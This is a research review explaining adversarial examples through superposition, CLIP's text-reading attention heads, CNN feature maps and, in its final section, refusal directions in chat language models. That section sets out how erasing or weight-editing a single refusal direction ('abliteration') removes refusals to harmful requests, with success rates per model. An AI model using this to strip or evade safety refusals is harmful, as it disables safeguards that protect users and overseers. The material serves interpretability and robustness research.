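The mixture hardly responds to an ordinary image, because the image contains so few of the patterns. If there are *d* patterns and *k* of them appear in each image, the response to an image of length 1 is at most about *k*/*d*. An attack of length 1 that spreads over all the patterns, each with the sign that favours the same label, produces a response of about *k*/√*d*. With 10,000 patterns and 27 in each image, these responses are 0.0027 and 0.27, so the mixture is a hundred times more sensitive to the attack than to real images.

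The mixture forms because each step of gradient descent adds to the weights whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the patterns always correlates slightly with the label. Ordinary images barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training doesn't remove it. The proof holds even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. A robust network exists for the same task. A suitable threshold filters out each neuron's faint responses, so the network can tolerate changes of length approaching 1/√*k*, or 0.19 in this example, while a linear classifier fails at around 1/√*d*, or 0.01. Adversarial training produces such a network by changing only a small fraction of the total squared weight.

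Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar pattern in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, its accuracy was above 80% on clean images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, its accuracy was above 65% on clean images and above 42% under attack. Adversarial training barely changed the direction of most neurons' weights, although ordinary training had moved them far from their random starting values. This fits the idea that adversarial training cleans existing features instead of replacing them, but it doesn't prove that the part removed was a dense mixture.

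In this theory the residue is in every neuron, so removing a few neurons would do little to fix the weakness. But the weakness is much more localized in terms of input directions. The attack in the proof moves every image along the same line, the weighted sum of all the patterns, and only the sign of the movement depends on the label. The same line works against independently trained networks, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. If the mixture had exactly the same proportions in every neuron, erasing that one direction from the input would disable it. This would remove little of an ordinary image, which has only about 1% of its length along that line when there are 10,000 patterns.

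So one weakness could be spread over all the neurons and still occupy a single direction, like the two functions that depend on the sum and the difference of the same pair of neurons. But the theorem bounds only the sizes and the average of the small parts, and doesn't show that the proportions are equal. Allen-Zhu and Li also expect real images to leave mixtures with more structure than their model has.

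### Features that overlap

A network that uses superposition can be fragile even if each of its features is sensible, because changing one feature also slightly changes the others that overlap with it.

Suppose a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.1 each, meaning that a change of 1 in any of them moves the target by 0.1. Without overlap, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can shift the target by 0.1. With overlap, the other features add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the total shift is 1.1. No single overlap matters much, because deleting one of the 100 features only reduces the shift to 1.09. Deleting half of them still leaves a shift of 0.6.

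The result is quite different if the limit of 0.1 applies to the total Euclidean length of the change. The attacker's best option is to divide the change among the features in proportion to their effect on the target, and the shift is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$$

Overlap now increases the shift by only 41%. The importance of superposition therefore depends on how we measure the size of an attack. Image attacks often limit the change to each pixel, but this doesn't mean an attacker can move every internal feature separately by the same amount.

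If *n* features have directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps of a feature with all the features, including itself, add up to at least *n*/*m* on average. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this average is at least 5, so a Euclidean attack can shift a typical feature at least √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it could without overlap. This calculation does not account for filtering by ReLU units, which can remove small amounts of interference.

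In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition by varying the sparsity of the data. When each feature is usually absent, overlapping features rarely appear together, so packing them tightly adds little reconstruction error. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attacks of limited Euclidean length rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

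Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present in the data from always to a tenth of the time. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend. When they kept the sparsity fixed, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps evidently matters as well as the amount.

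A third set of toy experiments shows why the arrangement matters. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks to find which of several classes had the most evidence in an input, with all the evidence passing through a narrow layer. They calculated the best possible attacks from the overlaps between classes. A standard search found attacks that had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones.

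Attacks also transferred between networks with similar overlaps. When features in the training data were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their classes almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

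That last result does not refute the linear explanation, even though these networks were linear and became perfectly robust. Stevinson and colleagues recalculated the true class after each attack and counted the attack as a success only if that class had not changed. In their task the true class is whichever has the largest sum of inputs, so many small changes that add up do change the correct answer, whereas they don't change what a photograph of a panda shows. The toy task therefore excludes by definition the kind of accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

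### Evidence from real classifiers

No one can measure all the overlaps between features in a real network, because no one has a complete list of the features. Gorton and Lewis instead looked for indirect evidence using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, each adversarially trained against attacks of a different size. For a given number of active SAE features, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. They take this as a sign of less superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis for the cause.

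Adversarial training might reduce the number of features that an image activates, which could lower the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without reducing superposition. Suppose two networks have features that don't overlap, and one uses 10 equally strong features per image while the other uses 50. An SAE limited to 8 features can capture 80% of the first network's activity but only 16% of the second's. The reconstruction errors differ greatly even though neither network has any superposition.

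With the same SAEs, an ordinary image activated an average of 126 features in the last stage of the network, while an image altered by a many-step attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks push on many overlapping features at once. However, a one-step attack of the kind used on the panda raised the number only to 128. The comparison also did not include images with random noise, so part of the increase could occur because the altered activations are unfamiliar.

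*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack together and so reduces superposition. Elimadi used the same toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training removed none at two of those levels.

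The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and allowed attacks a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 1. Weak features never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could swamp any of them. Ilyas and colleagues' theory requires fragile features that predict labels, but this network was trained to reconstruct its input and had no labels. In an earlier experiment with equally strong features, adversarial training also removed more features than ordinary training did, but Elimadi had selected the four sparsity levels because they showed this effect.

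If the explanation is right, it weakens the evidence from ResNet18. Lower superposition would be a by-product of losing the fragile features, and that loss might itself explain the robustness. To separate the effects of superposition and feature loss, researchers would have to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether vulnerability changes too. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis wrote that there was no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues have since come close, by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of trained image classifiers. Each class has its own direction in that layer, so the overlaps between classes can be calculated from the weights.

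They trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to pieces of an image, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The last column below is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy that survived |
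|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

The overlap between classes fell to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues cite the low accuracy at every width as evidence that vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity. It is at least as strong as evidence that overlap between classes isn't the main cause. A weaker attack might still reveal a difference, since this one made the networks misclassify most images at every width.

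The overlaps did predict the side effects of an attack. An attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps implied. Across the other eight classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The 0.89 is partly expected, because an attack has few directions in which to push when there are only two dimensions. More importantly, predicting which other classes an attack will disturb doesn't show whether it will succeed.

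The narrow layer also controls only the overlaps between classes at the end of the network. Most features are in earlier layers and have no labels. Widening those layers to give the features more room wouldn't isolate superposition, because larger networks also seem to represent more features. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) can increase the overlap without a narrow layer, but it also changes the rest of the network. A clean experiment would change only the angles between features while keeping the features and accuracy the same. No one has found a way to do that in a hidden layer of a real classifier.

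### Where the explanations conflict

Superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability, at least in toy models, but it isn't necessary. The logistic regression model that mistook 3s for 7s had a single output direction, so it didn't have to fit several features into fewer dimensions. The patterns in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof are all at right angles to each other, so the dense mixtures there don't come from overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

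The fragile-pattern and superposition explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its angle to the directions that decide the label. In one toy experiment, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training, and attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. So how a network encodes its inputs can determine which of them an attack exploits. Relatedly, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, on the same task, ordinary training leads to a fragile network and adversarial training leads to a robust one.

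The explanations also differ on how much accuracy a network should lose when it is made more robust. Removing dense mixtures should have almost no effect, because ordinary images barely activate them. Giving up fragile but useful patterns should reduce accuracy, and so should reducing superposition if the network has to represent fewer features. In the ResNet-34 experiment, accuracy on clean images fell from above 80% to above 65% as robustness rose. A drop that large suggests that adversarial training removed something the network had been using, and not only dense mixtures, but the accuracy figures can't show whether the network lost fragile patterns or the capacity that superposition had provided.

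## When does an attack run through a few identifiable parts?

For at least one kind of attack, deleting a few components helps more than expected under theories that trace adversarial examples to the whole network, which predict little benefit.

A typographic attack on CLIP adds a misleading word to an image. If "Goose" is written across a photograph of a cat, CLIP labels the photograph as a goose. CLIP is trained to turn pictures and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and its caption. It classifies a photograph by picking the candidate label whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP also learns to read words in images, probably because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture.

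### The heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched five CLIP models with vision transformers for the components that carry information about a word written in the image to the model's output. A vision transformer has one token for each patch of the image and a class token, which gathers information from the patches and ends up representing the whole image. At every layer, the team trained one linear classifier to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose steeply, until the word classifier was over 99% accurate at the last layer. The attention heads added information about the word, while the MLP neurons tended to reduce it.

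The team then scored every head by how much of the class token's attention it directs at text:

$$T = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\text{attention to patches containing text}}{\text{attention to all patches}}$$

In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The top-scoring head also attended strongly to the patches of some unaltered photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

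Hufe and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept an ablation only if it improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when the next ablation would have brought the total loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures to one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. By their count, the ablated heads were between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads, depending on the model. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes and includes, for comparison, a defence that finds and blurs the text in the picture.

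| Model | Heads ablated | Attacked pictures, no defence | Attacked, heads ablated | Attacked, text blurred | Ordinary pictures, no defence | Ordinary, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
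| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Blurring gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy any defence could recover, since the added word also covers part of the object. Ablating the heads recovered 67% to 92% as much accuracy as blurring did, so most of the attack's effect passes through these heads. Blurring was the better practical defence in all five models and needed no knowledge of the network's internals, although it has to run on every picture.

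The heads also matter for attacks that weren't used to select them. Hufe and colleagues selected the heads using pictures with digitally added words, then tested the models on photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes. Ablating the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points across three sets of these photographs. In a separate model for diagnosing skin cancer, added text reduced accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating heads raised it to 81.4%.

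Ablation made the models worse at reading, lowering their accuracy by 8 to 30 points when they had to pick the word in an image from a list. Their accuracy at recognising objects barely fell, because that rarely requires reading a label. After ablation, the largest model still picked the right word from the shorter lists 54% of the time, so other components must carry some information about the text.

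Hufe and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so their robustness figures may be too optimistic. They argue that testing them isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a written word, but an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever worked.

A different way of finding the heads led to similar results. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, sampled random directions in each head's output. They calculated whether attending more to the text would strengthen the output along those directions, and selected the heads with unusually high scores for their layer. In ViT-H, suppressing 4 heads raised accuracy on one set of attacked photographs from 53.4% to 66.5%, more than half of the largest gain they achieved. Suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3%, and suppressing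 24 brought no further improvement (75.9%). With 24 heads suppressed, the model still chose the written word for 14% of the pictures, compared with 42% originally.

These heads probably do more than read text in images. In a follow-up paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing the selected heads on every image could lower the largest model's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. They reduced the loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was much larger than its usual output on images without text. This selective version kept most of the gain in robustness, averaged over the five models.

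### The same ability in larger models

Many chatbots that accept pictures process them with a similar vision transformer and pass the result to a language model. Liu and colleagues ablated text-reading heads in seven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, then asked the models questions about pictures containing misleading words. Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points.

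One likely reason is that these models have no bottleneck like CLIP's class token. In CLIP, the written word can affect the label only through that token, and a few heads carry most of the information about the word to it. The larger models pass the vectors for all the patches to the language model, which may be able to combine the letters into a word itself. Hufe and colleagues had warned that their defence might be less effective in such systems because it blocked only the route to the class token.

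However, Liu and colleagues removed the selected heads' output at every patch, so the text must have travelled through other components. They may have missed some important heads because they scored heads using the first patch in place of the missing class token. The misleading words may also have harmed these models less, leaving less damage to undo. Even if a network can read, a typographic attack on it may not depend on only a few heads.

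### A head that copies the wrong letter

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies a much narrower ability, completing acronyms, in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. For example, the model should continue "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". The same researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024).

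They replaced each head's activations with those from a prompt that had a different third word. Three heads mattered most, and further experiments suggested that these heads find the third word and copy its capital letter. The team then searched a list of nouns for third words that made the model fail and collected 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A or S were heavily overrepresented. For these failures, the team measured how far each head's output pushed the model toward the correct letter or toward the strongest wrong one. On words beginning with A, all three heads pushed the model toward the wrong letter. Head 10.10 (head 10 in layer 10) pushed hardest, and it favoured the letter Q.

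This evidence is weaker than that from the CLIP experiments. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured what head 10.10 contributed to the errors but did not show that changing its output would correct them. Deleting the head would also make the model worse at completing acronyms, since it is one of the three heads that matter most for the task. The failures involved ordinary nouns, not disguised versions of inputs that the model handled correctly, so they are closer to a weakness on certain letters than to the attack on the panda photograph.

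### Small pixel changes can also be concentrated

In both cases, the attack exploits an ability that the network also uses for other purposes, such as reading or copying a letter. This suggests that an attack may be localized when it triggers a specialized ability and spread out when it relies on many arbitrary small changes to the input. Experiments with altered pixels support only part of this hypothesis.

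A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter's output is a feature map. In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) tested how much damage individual maps could do. They ran a network on an image and on its attacked copy, then moved some of the first layer's maps from the attacked run into the clean one. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, moving one set of 3 maps out of 16 reduced accuracy by 98%, while most of the other 559 sets of three did little. In a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, moving 4 maps out of 32 was enough to reduce accuracy by more than half. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also found that some maps within a layer were much easier to exploit than others.

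Coppola and Lee obtained these figures with Auto-PGD, an attack that increases the network's error as much as it can while changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. With two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier, including Carlini–Wagner, accuracy collapsed only after they moved nearly all 16 maps. But the maps with the largest effect on the logits were mostly the same for all three attacks.

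The difference may have more to do with how far each attack pushes the image than with where it acts. Suppose three maps carry 60% of an attack's effect. If the attack pushes the image twice as far as necessary to change the label, those three maps alone provide 1.2 times the necessary push, which is enough to change it. If the attack pushes the image only just far enough, they provide 0.6 times the necessary push and the label stays correct. Carlini–Wagner is designed to find the smallest change that works, so it pushes the image only slightly farther than necessary. The number of maps needed to change the label is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated an attack is.

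The most vulnerable maps tended to come from filters with larger weights, which magnify the input more. But weight size alone can't be the cause, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the weights without changing the damage a map can do.

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu restored clean activations to an attacked run of GoogLeNet, treating each filter as one neuron. They tested 256 images, each attacked toward a randomly chosen wrong label. For every image, one neuron stood out, and restoring it closed about 20% of the gap in logits between the clean and attacked runs. In the example they describe in detail, the average neuron closed 0.2%. Restoring small circuits, mostly of two or three neurons, closed about 26%.

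But the neuron that stood out differed from image to image, with 184 neurons across the 256 images. Even when Rathi and Yu attacked a single image with 256 different target labels, they found 54 different neurons. Repairing the neuron behind one attack would therefore leave most other attacks untouched, and even that attack would keep most of its effect. Nearly all of these neurons were in later layers, where they may represent features of particular classes, which would explain why they vary with the image and the target.

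Attacks spread with depth in a similar way in vision transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) counted neurons that ranked in the top 2% by importance for an attacked image but not for the original. There were few in the first three layers, compared with 30–40% in the middle layers and 60–70% in the late ones, and the share dropped again at the very end. Scaling down the activations of such neurons raised accuracy on attacked images to as much as 77.8% without retraining. So changing selected neurons can help even when the attack eventually affects much of the network. This fits the earlier finding that retraining a classifier's first layers can make it robust.

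### What makes an attack depend on few parts

Adversarial patches are a harder case for the hypothesis. A patch is a conspicuous, specially designed area that an attacker adds to a picture, and it doesn't need to contain text. According to *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a patch can fool a vision transformer by drawing attention to its own token, which then dominates the class token. The attack is localized in the picture and works through an identifiable mechanism, but it doesn't exploit a specialized ability like reading.

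*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) found that patch attacks developed for convolutional networks also work on vision transformers. Convolutional networks generally have no attention heads, so at least some patches must exploit something that both kinds of network share. A patch attack's success on a vision transformer therefore doesn't show that a few particular heads are responsible.

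*PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. In a test on brain scans, the model lost less performance under attack on images where its attention was more widely spread. Those images may have differed in other ways, but the argument suggests that concentrated information flow can be a weakness whatever the information is about.

An attack that relies on a specialized ability is easier to localize, mainly because the attacker has fewer choices. The word "Goose" can make CLIP label an image as a goose only if CLIP reads the word, so every typographic attack needs the attention heads that read text or some substitute for them. An attacker who can adjust 150,000 pixel values has many more ways to produce the same label and can use different neurons for each image. But if many components share the ability, or its results can reach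 the output by many routes, a developer has no small set of parts to remove.

Researchers are also more likely to find localized cases when they know what to look for. Hufe and colleagues could score attention heads on how much they attend to text because they knew which image patches contained it. Nobody has an equivalent map of the meaningful parts of a pixel attack.

One could test this more directly in CLIP by making it label the same cat photographs as geese in two ways, by writing "goose" on them and by changing their pixels imperceptibly, and then ablating the reading heads. If the hypothesis is right about these two attacks, ablation should stop most of the typographic attacks and few of the pixel attacks. If it stopped both, the pixel changes would probably be working through the reading heads too, even though no word is visible in the picture.

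## Is refusal carried by one direction, several or none?

Typographic attacks on CLIP are easy to localize because they all depend on the model's ability to read. Jailbreaks may also share a target, since each has to overcome a language model's training to refuse. If all refusals depend on one internal signal, very different prompts could succeed by suppressing it, but if there are several such signals, two jailbreaks might target entirely different ones.

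### How researchers find the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a single direction. It studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models are now old, but most later work starts from the same method.

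The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the request. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's answer. By this point the model has read the whole request but has not begun to reply. For every layer ℓ and every template position *i*, the team subtracted one average from the other:

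$$r_i^{\ell} = \text{mean}(h_i^{\ell} \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h_i^{\ell} \mid \text{harmless})$$

This produced one candidate direction per layer and position. They tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

To remove the direction, they scaled it to length 1, written $\hat{r}$, and subtracted the part of each activation that lies along it:

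$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

They did this at every layer and token position so that no layer could write the signal back. They added the direction *r* to the activations at a single layer.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga declined, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although they did somewhat worse on a test of common misconceptions.

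One result in the same paper fits a single direction less well. On a second set of harmful requests, removing the direction from Llama-2 70B gave an attack success rate of 62.9% without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), but only 4.4% with it. For Qwen 72B, the rate was 78–79% either way. So in Llama-2, something other than this direction could still prevent compliance.

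Arditi and colleagues searched for a single direction that controls refusal, so finding one doesn't rule out others. They call their result an existence proof. They also caution that the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction and improved it by gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages. They optimised the direction so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it made the model answer harmful ones and changed its answers to harmless ones as little as possible.

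They then searched for whole cones of such directions. If $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ are directions at right angles to each other, the cone contains every mixture

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

apart from zero. In all the models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the mixtures control refusal too. The control was uneven, however. The least effective of the 256 directions that they sampled from each cone became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

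A cone need not mean several mechanisms. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal when the activation's component along one direction *w* is large enough, and *w* is an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions. Adding a vector of length α along any of the five raises that component by α/√5, or about 0.45α, so a large enough α will cause a refusal in each case. Removal is a harder test, because if the refusal signal lies along *w*, removing one of the five directions takes away only a fifth of it. Wollschläger and colleagues' removal results are therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than their addition results.

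Directions at right angles can also affect each other. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along *v* and 1 along *r*, and a later layer adds half of the *v* component to *r*. This raises the *r* component to 2, but removing *v* beforehand keeps it at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed a similar interaction, in which removing either of two refusal directions at right angles weakened the other in later layers.

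They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing μ leaves the activations' cosine similarity with λ the same at every layer,

$$\cos(h_\ell, \lambda) = \cos(h_\ell^{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda)$$

and the same holds with λ and μ swapped. By penalising departures from this condition during the search, they found several refusal directions that came close to meeting it. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the one before. But removing them together worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, four or more of them did better than the original refusal direction.

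This is good evidence that one direction alone doesn't control refusal, but the mechanisms may be less separate than the condition suggests. Two directions can meet the condition and still contribute to the same later decision, for instance if a layer adds them and writes the result along a third direction. The search also used target answers that the model had produced with the original direction removed, so every new direction was optimized to reproduce the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

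### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a question too vague to answer or a task they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

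Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. As the steering grew stronger, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. A possible explanation, found using sparse autoencoders, is that the directions shared a core set of features but also drew on others specific to a few categories.

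Removing the directions gave more varied results. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories, 70% to 87% of refusals disappeared, depending on the model. Removing the best single-category direction eliminated only 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama 3, but 74% in Qwen.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in line with the measurements. If a request activates the shared part and its own specific part equally, removing another category's direction erases only half of the shared signal. Averaging all eleven directions keeps the shared part whole but shrinks each specific part to an eleventh of its length, and removing that average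 erases the shared signal completely. The simple model can't be the full explanation, because removing most of the single-category directions in Gemma worked even less well than it would suggest, but it shows that eleven different directions can all contain the same signal.

### Registering harm and complying anyway

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful and then act on that information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found signals for these two steps at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied. Activations at the last token of the chat template clustered by whether the model would refuse.

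Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the team followed a harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

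The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence than the unchanged "No", because merely pushing the model towards refusing wouldn't produce it. In a discussion under the team's post about the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that the refusal direction seems to elicit words of refusal directly. If "No" is one of those words, the model could give that answer whether or not its assessment of the request had changed.

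If the refusal and harmfulness signals are separate, a jailbreak could suppress only the refusal signal, and Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks do this. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. However, *HARC* (2026) found that one attack suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both.

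The harm and refusal signals are separate but connected. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took 42 pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests and patched activations from one to the other in OLMo-3-7B. Patching only the harm direction reproduced about a third of the full patch's effect on the refusal signal, so most of what drives refusal in this model must come from elsewhere in the activations.

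### Many components, one bottleneck

Refusal can depend on a single direction even though it may draw on several signals and many components may contribute to it. Suppose fifty attention heads each add 0.2 along one direction, for a total of 10, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5. Deleting ten heads leaves 8, so the model still refuses, but erasing the direction leaves 0, so it complies. Refusal would therefore look distributed to an experimenter who deleted heads and localized to one who erased the direction.

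A direction like this is a bottleneck, a low-dimensional part of activation space that a behaviour has to pass through, however many components write to it. Erasing it therefore disables the behaviour. Most of these components may also have other functions, so deleting them could harm the model far more than erasing the direction would.

In OLMo-3-7B, many components contribute to a single refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head contributed to it. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP neurons supplied 38% of everything written along the direction. Even so, a weight edit that removed this one direction eliminated refusals on a set of held-out harmful requests. Siu and colleagues similarly found that the refusal direction depends on about a third of a model's attention and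 MLP blocks.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how many dimensions the activations use at the last template token before the answer. If $v_i$ is the variance of the activations along their *i*-th principal axis, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

The ratio equals 10 if the activations vary equally along ten axes, and approaches 1 if nearly all the variation is along one axis. It was about 15 in OLMo-3, 9 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the first three models, tokens inside the request had ratios above 30.

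All four models therefore have a narrow channel just before the answer, but this doesn't show that refusal has to pass through it. The token there is the same for every request, which may limit how much its activations vary. The channel can also carry information about other aspects of the answer, and refusal may depend on activations outside it. Only an intervention can show whether refusal depends on one direction.

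### Where one direction is not enough

When Reblitz-Richardson removed single directions from the same four models, the results differed sharply.

| Model | Effect of removing one direction | Single-direction bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | refusals fell from 100% to 0% | apparently yes |
| OLMo-3-7B | refusals fell from 57.5% to 0% | apparently yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusals fell from 90% to 47.5% | partial |
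| GPT-OSS-20B | at most 4% of refusals became coherent answers | none found |

These differences don't form a simple trend over time. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared the older and newer releases in five pairs of open models and found that the newer ones were not always more resistant to having refusal removed.

Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction by editing the weights of one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues blocked theirs at every layer, so some of the remaining refusals in Llama may come from layers that the edit didn't touch. The direction also carries more than refusal in this model, because removing it reduced accuracy on questions of moral judgment from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size barely changed accuracy.

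The method of removal matters in OLMo too. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the direction from the activations after layer 16 instead of editing the weights, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model switched from compliance to refusal on 33 requests and from refusal to compliance on 17. Its text was coherent in all of these cases. OLMo's clean result in the table therefore holds for the weight edit but not for every way of removing the direction.

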